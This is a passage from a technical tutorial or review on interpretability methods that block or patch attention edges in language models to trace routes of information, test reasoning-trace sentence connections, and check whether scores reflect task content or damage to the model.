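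### A route with a backup

A very different arrangement can produce the same small direct effect. In the task with shapes and letters, Gandikota and colleagues asked "What is the letter inside the star?" and had the model answer after a colon. At the word "star", the model computes which panel has the star, and it then needs that location at the colon. Seven tokens separate "star" from the colon, including the question mark and the markers that open the model's turn.

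| Blocked from reading "star" | Right answers kept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0% |
| The colon | 99.7% |
| The seven tokens in between | 90.6% |
| The colon and the tokens in between | 25.3% |

Each image has four panels, so 25.3% is about what guessing would give. Blocking the same positions from the token just before "star" left 99.9% of answers correct, so the loss wasn't caused simply by blocking attention.

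Either route is nearly enough without the other, and the direct effect therefore depends on whether the relays are open when one measures it:

$$\underbrace{100.0 - 99.7}_{\text{relays open}} = 0.3 \qquad\qquad \underbrace{90.6 - 25.3}_{\text{relays blocked}} = 65.3$$

Both figures are correct, and they are in percentage points. The first comes from an ordinary knockout of the direct edges. A researcher who ran only that knockout would have concluded that no information from "star" reaches the colon.

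The letter itself also had two routes from the image to the colon. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the colon from attending to the image in every head, 98.5% of answers survived. When they instead blocked the tokens between "star" and the colon from attending to the image, 96.4% survived. Only 2.6% survived when they blocked those tokens and also the 32 heads that normally carry the letter to the colon.

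Blocking just those 32 heads left 88.2% of answers right, fewer than blocking every head at the colon from attending to the image. The remaining heads may have brought in misleading content from the image when the usual heads were blocked.

### What a full direct cut leaves in place

Blocking the direct edges in every layer removes the need to choose a window of layers, but information can still travel through intermediate positions. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied why models do worse when the question comes before the image than when it comes after. In all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked attention from the answer position to the question, to the image, or to a random stretch of text of the same size. The table gives the change in accuracy on 250 items, in percentage points.

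| Answer position blocked from | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Accuracy before the cuts was 57.6% with the question first and 58.8% with the question last. Only the drops of 5.6 and 9.6 points (a net loss of 14 and 24 correct answers out of 250) were clearly different from zero.

Abhinandan and colleagues state that their knockout leaves the question in the prompt, where every other position can still read it, so its content can reach the answer through the positions in between. They attribute the small drop in accuracy to this indirect route and interpret the scores as a measure of direct reading only.

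This matters most in the column where the question comes first. The image positions can then attend to the question, and the study's measurements show that they do, since their vectors differed more from the image-only vectors than when the question came last. The score of +0.4 therefore doesn't show that the answer was independent of the question. The fall of 9.6 points is also ambiguous, because the cut removed both the image positions and any information they carried from the question. Blocking attention from the image positions to the question, while leaving all edges to the answer open, would help separate these two effects.

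### From the image to the answer

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested the direct connection from image to answer and the first step of the indirect route, from image to question. They gave LLaVA-1.5-13b, an open model with 40 layers, an image followed by a question, using about 920 questions of each of six types. They blocked attention along each connection in windows of 9 layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

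Blocking attention from the last position to the image had little effect for most question types and a slight effect for open questions about attributes. Blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Blocking attention from the question to the image lowered it most, by an average of about 60% in roughly the first five layers. Four of the six question types showed a second fall, averaging 21%, around layer 10.

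The direct edges stayed open during that last cut, but they could not make up for the loss. This is the opposite of what happened with "star", where the answer mostly survived when the tokens in between lost access. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues therefore have good evidence for a relay, which the small direct effect alone would not have provided. Their windows do not rule out that the last position reads the image in two distant groups of layers, either of which is enough. The studies of safety verdicts and of question order make this less likely, although they used other models. Both blocked the direct image edges in all layers, with the question after the image, and found little or no effect.

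When the researchers blocked only the parts of the image that showed the objects in the question, they mostly reproduced the second fall, while blocking the rest of the image mostly reproduced the first. They take this to mean that information about the general scene reaches the question's words first, followed by information about the relevant objects. The second fall is safer evidence of task information, because masking most of an image in the first layers also shifts a lot of attention weight elsewhere, and some of the first fall could be damage from that shift.

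Being close to the answer does not by itself make text an important relay. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a passage that supported different answers, along with an instruction about which to trust. Blocking attention from the generated tokens to the image or the passage had a marginal effect, while blocking their attention to the instruction had a large one. The researchers then split the instruction into the words that named the trusted source and the words that set the answer format, such as a request for a single word. Both parts were near the answer, but only the words naming the source were an important relay.

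### Telling the routes apart

The total cut should come first, in all layers. If it has no more effect than blocking an unrelated source of similar size, the source doesn't matter for this outcome and there is no route to look for. Otherwise, the direct cut and the first-leg cut separate the possibilities:

| Direct cut | First-leg cut | Total cut | Route supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Small effect | Large effect | Direct |
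| Small effect | Large effect | Large effect | Relayed |
| Small effect | Small effect | Large effect | Doubled, with either route enough |
| Large effect | Large effect | Large effect | Both routes needed, or each carries a different part |

The "star" experiment clearly fits the third row. The grammatical-number results fit the second row best but could also belong in the third, because the first-leg cut is missing. For the safety verdicts, the weak direct effect and the large effects of the other cuts suggest the second row. The direct edges still appear to contribute, since blocking them as well as the relays lowered the range from 18–51% to 12–20%.

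Windows are most useful after this step, to check the order of the connections. In a relayed route, the relays have to attend to the source before the destination attends to the relays. If the first connection matters only in later layers than the second, the proposed relay can't be right.

When information can travel by two routes, patching can show which one it normally takes, as in the object-recognition experiments by Salazar and colleagues. Gandikota and colleagues replaced the values that 16 heads at the colon read with values from a prompt that pointed to a different panel. Replacing the values from "star" onward changed the answer to that panel's letter in 87.5% of cases. Replacing only the value at "star" did so in 47.3% of cases, compared with 9.9% for the question mark alone and at most 0.2% for any other single position. So when both routes are open, the colon gets the information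 mostly from "star" directly, even though blocking that edge changes almost nothing.

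## Measuring connections between sentences and other groups in long texts

The "Mary" sentence has only 91 pairs of positions, so an experimenter can test them all. A text of $n$ tokens has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair needs its own forward pass, so 600 tokens of code would take 179,700 passes. If the code has 30 lines, testing pairs of lines instead takes 435 passes.

To score the connection between two lines, the experimenter blocks every edge from any token in the first line to any token in the second, in all heads and layers, and runs the model once. With 20 tokens per line, this cuts 400 pairs of positions at once. The resulting score usually differs from the sum of the scores for cutting each pair separately. Suppose a variable's name occurs twice in a line and the model needs to read only one of them. Cutting either occurrence alone changes nothing, so the separate scores add up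 to zero, but cutting both might lower the logit difference by 3. If the model needs both occurrences, cutting either or both might lower it by 3, so the separate scores add up to 6 while the joint score is 3.

Longer groups also tend to score higher because the cut removes more attention connections. A fair comparison is between groups of similar length, or between a group and a random stretch of text of the same length.

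### Shortcuts for searching long texts

The 2023 ARENA project that introduced the term "connectedness" also developed three ways to avoid testing every pair. Each one skips connections that are probably weak.

The first, backtracking, starts from the last token, where the model makes its prediction:

1. Measure the connection from every earlier position to the last one.
2. Keep the positions whose score is above a threshold, ignoring the sign so that harmful connections also count.
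3. For each position kept, measure the connections into it from all earlier positions, and apply the threshold again.
4. Stop when no new position passes.

In the "Mary" sentence, the first step takes 13 passes. If only "Mary" and the second "John" exceed the threshold, and the search then adds the first "John" and "went", the whole search takes 30 passes instead of 91. In a 600-token text, a search that keeps ten positions takes about 3,600 passes if those positions are, on average, halfway through the text.

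Backtracking can miss a source whose information can also reach the target through other tokens. In the "star" experiment, for example, cutting the direct edges to the colon changed almost nothing, so a search from the colon would drop "star" in the first step. The search could still find "star" later, but only if one of the seven tokens in between passed the threshold by itself.

The second shortcut, bisecting, splits the text into two halves and measures the connection between them. It then keeps splitting each part in two until only single tokens remain. After each split, it always measures the connection between the two new parts, but it measures connections between parts of different groups only if the connection between those groups passed the threshold.

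For 512 tokens with a single strong connection between the two halves, bisecting takes 543 passes, compared with 130,816 for testing every pair. But if every connection is strong, bisecting takes 174,251 passes, about a third more than testing every pair, because it also tests the larger groups.

Suppose a fact appears once in each half of the text, and the model needs it at the end and can get it from either copy. Cutting the first half from the second leaves the copy in the second half, so the score is zero and the search skips all the smaller connections within that one. Cutting the other copy also scores zero. If both copies are in the same group, the group passes the threshold, but once the search splits the group between them, neither part passes, so the search can't locate the strong connection it found.

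Helpful and harmful connections can also cancel. The first half of the "Mary" sentence contains both "Mary" and the first "John", whose connections to END have opposite effects.

The project also combined the two methods by working back from the last token and bisecting the earlier text to find each destination's sources. Finding one strong source among 512 positions this way takes 18 passes.

The third shortcut, splitting, divides the text at natural boundaries rather than into equal halves, which can cut a function definition in two. For example, it can split first at newlines and then at the punctuation between sentences. It then searches the parts as bisecting does. The groups are easier to interpret, but the threshold causes the same problems. A comment that repeats what a function does is a separate unit from the function, and the model may need only one of them.

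One check that takes little compute is to block all the discarded connections together in a final pass. If the answer barely changes, the search probably missed little. A large change is harder to interpret, because blocking so many connections at once may itself break the model.

### Turning scores into a graph

An information-flow graph has a node for each token or group and an arrow from each source to its destination. In the ARENA project's graphs, green arrows mark connections that help the task and red arrows mark connections that harm it. The graphs usually include only the ten connections with the largest absolute scores, because a complete graph of a long text is unreadable.

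A graph of the ten highest-scoring connections shows 11% of the token pairs in the "Mary" sentence but only about one in 18,000 of the pairs in a 600-token text. It has ten arrows even if all the scores are noise, and it leaves out connections that are weak separately but strong together. Even in the "Mary" sentence, the connection between the two mentions of "John" scored only about 0.1 and missed the top ten, though the students had expected it from earlier research.

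Strong connections from line A to line B and from B to the last token don't prove that information from A reaches the last token through B. B might pass A's information to a third line, while the last token takes other information from B. To test the route, one can run the model with B's attention to A blocked, store the keys and values at B, and patch them into a normal run only where the last token attends to B. If the answer changes about as much as it did when B's attention to A was blocked, most of the effect goes through that route.

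### A test on Python code

The ARENA students tried their method on a longer prompt with Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The prompt was a Python file of more than 560 tokens that defined four classes, six functions and three variables. It ended with an unfinished call to `calculate_circumference`, which the model had to complete with the right variable.

The function's definition specifies an argument of class `B`, and a later line creates `bar` as an object of that class, so the right answer is `bar`. The class and variable names have no useful meaning, so the model has to combine the two definitions. A smaller Pythia model could not do this reliably.

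The students first zeroed the attention between every pair of tokens, though they advise against doing this routinely because it takes so much computation. The graph had two clusters of connections, around the definitions of `bar` and `calculate_circumference`. Many connections within the clusters were weak, with scores typically just over 0.1, so a graph of only the top ten connections could have missed them. But the variable's name had by far the strongest connection to the end of the prompt.

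They then split the prompt at newlines and measured the connections between lines. The top ten now included clear connections from the two relevant definitions to the function call.

Both graphs also contained arrows that the students could not explain. In the token graph, several ran from the first newline to much later tokens, including another newline at position 564. The students suspected that damage from the intervention caused these arrows, although they had expected such damage mainly between very early tokens. The first newline might also be an attention sink, but it would have to carry some content, since zeroing attention to an empty sink changes little. In the line graph, the definition of `calculate_area` had a strong connection to `calculate_circumference`, which doesn't use it. The model also did better when the students blocked attention within some of the other function definitions.

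They drew two hypotheses from this prompt. The first is that in long prompts, the information for a task is spread over many tokens, so each token matters little. The second is that the model gathers the information from a unit, such as a function definition, at a token near the unit's end, and the last token of the prompt reads it from there.

Both hypotheses are reasonable, but one prompt and one model can't establish either. Low scores for single tokens fit the first hypothesis, but they would also occur if the model could fill in a missing token from the rest of the code, or if relays delivered the same information. The line graph does little to test the second hypothesis because cutting a whole line removes its last token along with the rest. A better test would leave only the last token of each definition readable. Geva and colleagues did this for the names of people and things and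 found that the last token was usually enough, but a function definition is much longer than a name.

### Masking sentences in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, producing a reasoning trace that can run to thousands of tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured connections between sentences in traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 48 layers. The study used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

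A trace of that length has nearly 8.9 million pairs of tokens and 10,296 pairs of sentences. Bogdan and colleagues needed only about 144 passes. In each pass, they blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer, and recorded how the model's predictions changed over the rest of the trace. The model read the original trace each time instead of writing a new one, so a single pass gave that sentence's effect on every later sentence.

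Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence between the model's predictions for token $t$ with and without the mask. For a later sentence $j$ whose tokens form the set $T_j$, the score of sentence $i$ is

$$C(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|T_j|} \sum_{t \in T_j} \ln D_t$$

The logarithm has a large effect on the ranking. Suppose masking gives one of ten tokens $D_t = 1$ and the other nine $D_t = 0.0001$. The plain average is about 0.1, and the average logarithm is −8.3. If all ten tokens instead have $D_t = 0.001$, the plain average is 100 times smaller, but the average logarithm is higher, at −6.9. The logarithm favors small changes throughout a sentence over a large change at the one token that may hold the sentence's result.

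In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared both versions with their own method, AttriCoT, which deletes a step and measures the change in the log-probability of each later step. It also takes one pass per deleted step. To judge a method, they removed up to a fifth of the earlier steps, starting with those the method ranked highest, and measured how far the log-probability of a later step fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for grade-school math problems; higher values are better.

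| Method | DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors masking, with the logarithm | 183.3 | 98.5 |
| Thought Anchors masking, without it | 195.6 | 161.3 |
| Zeroing attention in one layer | 107.1 | 58.3 |

Dropping the logarithm helped in all four models tested. AttriCoT's lead is less impressive because the test scores methods by the fall in log-probability after deletion, which is also what AttriCoT measures. The last method saves computation by changing attention in one layer and estimating the output with a shortened network. Its poor results are unsurprising, since it changes only one layer.

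Bogdan and colleagues compared their scores with results from resampling, which changes nothing inside the model. They had the model replace a sentence with one of a different meaning and continue from there, generating 100 continuations per sentence. They then measured how much less often a given later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared.

The two sets of scores agreed weakly. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.27. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, and its average rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and measures a partly different kind of effect. But if both methods give higher scores to closer sentences, that alone could produce a positive correlation, even among sentences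 fewer than five apart.

### Whether masking isolates direct effects

Bogdan and colleagues intended masking to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, and resampling to capture the indirect effects. However, masking a sentence from all later text also cuts the indirect paths through the sentences in between, because their tokens can't attend to it either.

Blocking all later tokens from attending to a sentence in every layer has almost the same effect as deleting the sentence. The causal mask already prevents earlier tokens from attending to it, so every token outside the sentence gets exactly the vectors it would get if the sentence were missing and the rest of the text kept its original position numbers.

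Only the words in between stay the same. The model generated them while it could still attend to the masked sentence, so they may repeat or use its content. The table compares the mask with a narrower cut and with resampling.

| Route from sentence $i$ to sentence $j$ | $i$ masked from all later text | $i$ masked only from $j$ | $i$ replaced and the rest rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attention | Blocked | Blocked | Changed |
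| Vectors of the sentences in between | Blocked | Open | Changed |
| Words of the sentences in between | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |

The middle column gives the direct effect in the sense used for relays. *CASE* (2026) states this formally for a model that reads an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then answers. Masking only the answer's attention to the instruction, while holding the states at the reasoning positions fixed, makes the answer independent of the instruction. Scoring all the sentences in an average trace this way would take 10,296 passes instead of 144.

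The claim is easier to defend if "direct" means only that the effect does not depend on rewriting the sentences in between. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) uses the word in roughly this way for a method that deletes an earlier step, keeps the text of the others, and has the model regenerate a later step. The distinction hardly matters for neighboring sentences, which have no sentence between them.

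Whether a connection is direct or indirect does matter for the main example in *Thought Anchors*, where the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first proposes 20 and writes in sentence 12 that it will check this. It then calculates 19, points out the conflict in sentence 43, returns to it in sentence 65, and explains the error in sentence 66. The scores had local peaks for the connections from 12 to 43, from 43 to 65 and from 12 to 66. Bogdan and colleagues tentatively interpret these as a circuit for self-correction. But 53 sentences separate 12 from 66, and masking sentence 12 also changes the vectors at 43 and 65. The peak from 12 to 66 could therefore come from a direct connection or from a route through those two sentences.

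### Deleting sentences from legal reasoning

In a five-day ARENA project in 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied these methods to invented criminal cases. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reasoned about each case and then gave a verdict of guilty or innocent. The team deleted sentences instead of masking them because deletion was simpler to implement. They note that the only difference is that all later tokens shift earlier by the length of the deleted sentence.

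Most of the strong connections were between neighboring sentences, but some were between sentences far apart. One trace was about a man who had 47 grams of cocaine and said it was for his own use, while the law presumed an intent to sell above 28 grams. Sentence 3 of the trace affected sentence 19. Both begin with "The prosecution says" and mention the 28-gram threshold.

JeaniceK and colleagues caution that this connection, like several other long ones, may come from the repeated wording. Many models have induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy what came next. Deleting the earlier sentence would then make the later one harder to predict, even if the argument didn't depend on the earlier sentence. Rewording the earlier sentence without changing its meaning could test this. If the connection disappears, it probably came from the wording.

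They also linked strongly connected sentences into chains, penalizing links between neighboring sentences. In the cocaine case, the chain ran through sentences 3, 17, 18, 19, 24, 25 and 26, from the legal threshold to a tentative verdict of innocent. They found it fairly coherent but repetitive. But each link is measured separately, so the chain has the same weakness as a row of arrows in a graph. Any chain of sentences about the main issue of a case would also tend to look coherent.

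Deleting facts from the indictment most affected the sentences that restated those facts. Finding out how the model used a fact in its reasoning would have required removing the restatements too, but there wasn't time to do this.

### How distance affects the scores

Later studies confirm that distance strongly influences these scores. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, masked short spans of text while Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, worked through additions step by step. Masking a span changed the predictions for the next span by an average KL divergence of 0.75 to 1.42, depending on which of three training stages was tested. For spans at least 11 steps away, the average was 0.01 to 0.02, more than 60 times smaller.

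Distance can account for most of the pattern in the scores, which is a problem even though nearby steps probably do matter more in an addition. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,260 reasoning traces with links between the steps, for example from a premise to the conclusion it supports. After checking the scheme by hand on 31 other traces, they used Gemini models to annotate the large set. They then tested whether Thought Anchors masking could predict the links in traces from Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B.

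The masking scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the few steps just before it. Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that had no link in the annotations. Only 23% were annotation errors, and in the rest, the steps were clearly unconnected or connected only through other steps.

The annotations describe how a reader would connect the steps, while masking measures what changes the model's predictions, so the two can differ. For example, a model can depend on an earlier step for its format or vocabulary. Still, the result means that high scores alone don't show how the argument is structured. It would help to compare each score with the average for pairs the same distance apart. A score of 0.2 would be low for neighbors in Dalton's additions but about ten times the average or more for distant steps.

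A high KL score also doesn't mean that the model needed a step to get the answer right. In Dalton's traces, masking spans in the last fifth changed the predictions at the answer much more than masking earlier spans, but the probability of the model's original answer rose slightly on average.

### Statements that matter only together

Dalton's additions also include a clear case of two sentences that can stand in for each other. In column addition, one statement typically produces a carry ("write down 2, carry 1"), and the next uses it ("2 + 4 + 1"). Dalton blocked one or both and let the model write the rest of the solution. Blocking only the statement that used the carry changed the digit in that column about as often as blocking a random span. Blocking both statements changed the digit more often.

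The table gives the share of final answers that were completely right.

| Training stage | Nothing blocked | Random pair blocked | Both carry statements blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| After preference training | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a sample of only about 28 problems. For the digit in the affected column, the difference from random pairs was clear only in the final model. Blocking both statements also changed other digits and made the model less likely to finish properly, so losing the carry may not fully explain the result.

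A search that tested these statements one at a time could easily have discarded both. Testing all pairs of sources takes a lot of computation, since a trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs. As a compromise, Wei and colleagues deleted each step separately and then deleted an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. This raised the Llama model's result only from 231.0 to 232.4. That isn't good evidence that joint effects are rare, because they fitted all the results to a model in which the effects of separate steps add up. For a trace of 100 steps, they would also have sampled only about 2% of the pairs.

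A more practical approach is to choose the pairs by their content, as Dalton did, or to start by cutting a large group. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) did the latter with a model that reasons in a series of vectors instead of words. Blocking the answer from attending to any of the six reasoning steps or the markers around them lowered accuracy to 3.8%, so the answer depended on something in that group. The experimenter can then reopen one step at a time to see which ones are enough to restore accuracy. This can reveal backups that separate cuts miss, because each step is tested while the others are blocked and can't replace it.

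## Checking whether a score reflects the task or damage to the model

Cutting a connection can change the answer even if the connection carried nothing the task needed. The cut may put the model in a state that never arises on ordinary text, which is enough to make later layers go wrong. Hofstätter and cozyfractal, who ran the ARENA project, call this kind of damage "hemorrhage" and contrast it with a surgical cut that removes one piece of information. They expect most interventions to fall between the two.

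An unusual internal state isn't enough to prove damage. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions push a network's states outside their natural distribution, and that this is sometimes harmless. One has to look at behavior instead, and there are three main signs of damage:

- Outputs that shouldn't depend on the connection change too. For example, GPT-2 stops expecting a person at END, when it should only have lost the means to choose between "Mary" and "John".
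- Cutting similar connections that should be irrelevant hurts just as much.
- The effect vanishes when the experimenter patches the connection instead of cutting it.

Each sign can also have an innocent cause, so it helps to start with a case where researchers already know much of the answer.

### What the known mechanism predicts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small handles the "Mary" sentence in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They traced the computation back from the output and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Five of the classes do most of the work:

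1. At "went", previous-token heads copy in the name from the position before it, the first "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went", which now holds a copy of the name. Both detect that the name has occurred before.
3. At END, S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and bring over information about the repeated name.
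4. This changes the queries of the name-mover heads at END. They attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name to the output.

The information in step 3 mostly indicates where the repeated name first occurred. When Wang and colleagues altered only this position information in the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

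The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when the regular name movers are missing. The score from "Mary" to END is a net effect, because the negative name movers counteract the name movers on the same connection.

The mechanism predicts five helpful connections. Hofstätter and cozyfractal zeroed the attention between each pair of positions and checked which of the five had effects among the ten largest.

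| Predicted connection | Heads responsible | Result of zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" to END | Name movers | In the top ten |
| First "John" to "went" | Previous-token heads | In the top ten |
| "went" to second "John" | Induction heads | In the top ten |
| First "John" to second "John" | Duplicate-token heads | Helpful, but only 0.1 |
| Second "John" to END | S-inhibition heads | In the top ten |

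The low score for the two mentions of "John" is consistent with the mechanism, because information about the repetition can also reach the second "John" through "went" when the direct connection is cut. Cutting both connections into the second "John" would show whether one compensates for the loss of the other.

### The arrows that nobody predicted

The other six arrows in the top ten ran from "When" and "Mary" to "and", from "and" to each "John", from "gave" to END, and from the first "John" to END. Hofstätter and cozyfractal suspected that most of them reflected damage to the model. "And" is the third token, so it can attend to only three positions, including itself, and zeroing one of them can remove most of a head's attention.

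They then patched each connection with content from "When Felix and Sarah went to the store, Diego gave a book to". The arrows from "When" to "and" and from "and" to "John" disappeared, which they took as confirmation that damage to the model had caused those arrows.

This doesn't follow for the arrow from "When", which comes before the two prompts first differ, so patching it gives exactly zero whatever the reason for the zeroing score. The missing arrows from "and" to "John" are better evidence because "and" follows a name that changed. But "and" could also supply something that later positions need whichever names are in the sentence. Zeroing would remove this content, while patching would keep it.

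The harmful connection from the first "John" to END is the best supported of the six. It appeared with every intervention tried, and name movers explain it because they still give some weight to the first "John" and copy it.

The role of "gave" is less clear. Zeroing produced an arrow from "gave" to END, but patching produced an arrow into "gave" instead. Hofstätter and cozyfractal suggest that "gave" picks up the repeated name from the position before it and passes it on to END. The first-leg and second-leg cuts used for relays could test this.

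Patching also produced arrows from names to themselves, because the patch changes what a position reads from itself. These arrows don't measure connections between different positions.

### What one sentence and a list of ten can establish

If the top ten were chosen at random from the 91 pairs, they would include at least four of the five predicted connections about once in 2,700 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. Both predicted connections through "went" appeared, and these were much more specific predictions than that the names and END would matter, which anyone might have guessed. The test is good evidence that zeroing can find real connections.

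Comparing the arrows with the known mechanism gives only weak evidence about how often zeroing produces false arrows. The mechanism didn't predict six of the ten arrows, but it is incomplete, so any of those six could be real. Its 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's average logit difference, but Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal affected the 26-head circuit and the full model very differently. The effects differed by up to 3.09, compared with an average logit difference of 3.56.

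The evidence for the known mechanism also comes from interventions. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names, which keeps the information those prompts share.

One sentence isn't enough to represent the task either. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because an accurate answer has to score higher than every other token, not just the other name. A stronger test would score all 91 pairs on, say, 100 prompts covering both name orders and count how often each pair reaches the top ten. That takes 9,200 forward passes, which is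 little compute for a model of this size.

### Checking the code first

A bug can look just like damage, so the first controls test the software. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a model that chooses between answer options in a single forward pass. Each option has a name and a description, and a marker token in front of it gives the option's score. Before cutting anything, they made three checks:

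- Patching a layer with its own activations changed the output by exactly zero.
- The attention weights of each destination summed to one in every head.
- On 48 test items, the logits differed from those of the standard code by at most 0.00006, and the chosen answers were the same.

The second check needs a small change for zeroing. After the cut, the weights should fall short of one by exactly the weight removed.

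A causal model allows more tests with known answers. Cutting "Mary" to END must leave the vectors at the other 13 positions unchanged. Patching from a source before the first difference between two prompts, such as "When", must give a score of zero. If the experimenter masks "Mary" before the softmax for every later position in all layers, replacing "Mary" with "Alice" must not change the logits at END, apart from rounding. Any larger change means the code has left an edge open. This last test doesn't work for zeroing, because the key of "Mary" still enters the softmax and affects the weights on the other sources.

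### Cutting edges that should not matter

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, compared their main cut with two controls. They used questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a white American presenter for a talk on Feng Shui, with "either" as the third option. Each of their 847 pairs of prompts had a version with the culturally related identity and one with an unrelated identity in its place. For each prompt, they computed

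$$S = \ln \frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person}) + P(\text{second person})}$$

and took the average difference in $S$ between the two versions as the strength of the cultural association.

They found two or three heads per model whose attention from the identity to the cultural item distinguished the two versions, then masked those edges for the related identity. As controls, they masked the same kind of edge in the same heads for the other person in the question, and masked the related identity's edges in 100 random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in the strength of the association for the four instruction-tuned models.

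| Model | Related identity's edges | Other identity's edges | Random heads, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | +0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | 0.0 ± 0.7% |
| Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −0.2 ± 0.8% |

None of the 400 random cuts had as large an effect as cutting attention in the chosen heads. If disturbing attention in those heads had caused general damage, the values in the second column would probably have fallen too, but they rose slightly. In the base versions of the models, the main cut lowered the association by 9 to 17%, and the control either raised it or made no clear difference.

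The prompts covered only 66 cultural items, and prompts about the same item aren't independent. Floro and Benedetto therefore averaged the results for each item and ran paired t-tests on the 66 averages. They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant.

One weakness is that the heads were chosen for distinguishing the two versions of a prompt and then tested on the same distinction. The paper acknowledges this and points out that nothing in the selection favored the related identity's edges over the other person's.

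In the "Mary" sentence, a good control for the edge to END would have a similar attention weight and a similar length of $A_j v_j$, so that cutting it disturbs the head about as much. "Store" might serve in some heads. "When" would be a bad choice because it is probably an attention sink. With $R$ random cuts and scores $C_r$, a simple p-value for the score $C$ is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : |C_r| \ge |C|\}}{R + 1}$$

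A hundred random cuts therefore can't give a p-value below about 0.01.

### Making a disturbance of the same size

Matched edges never match perfectly. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, avoided the problem by disturbing the same place by the same amount. They replaced the output of one block of an image classifier with its average over a set of images. They then shuffled the entries of the resulting change and added the shuffled version instead. The difference in accuracy shows how much the content mattered:

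$$C_{\text{content}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}$$

In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount. The 90% interval for the average content effect was −0.044 to +0.016 points, within the 0.10 points of zero that Kousar and Zia had decided beforehand to treat as equivalent to no effect. This is a stronger test than failing to find a significant difference. The method can detect larger content effects, which reached 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 point in Swin-T, both image transformers.

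One can apply this test to an attention edge by shuffling the entries of the change that cutting the edge makes to the residual stream at END. Shuffling can put large entries in dimensions where entries are normally small, so it helps to repeat the test with random sign changes, as Kousar and Zia did.

A component may still be useful even if its real and shuffled effects match. Removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type had an effect 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time. That was far larger than the effect of shuffled changes to the same blocks, so the blocks did carry important content together.

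### Testing what should survive the cut

Khan and colleagues wanted to know why Laya often follows an option's name when it conflicts with the description. They moved each name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description. They also tested the same attention cuts with the names in their original places, where a damaged model should do worse.

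| What they removed from a fine-tuned Laya | Followed the misplaced name | Right with original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Attention from markers to option names, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| 80 heads with the largest effects | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| 80 random heads, mean of five sets | 66.8% | 85.2% |

Removing the 80 heads ruined the model's ordinary performance, so damage could account for much of the removal's effect. Cutting the edges to the names left ordinary performance intact. The first column alone doesn't show this difference, because the cuts in the second and third rows look similarly successful there.

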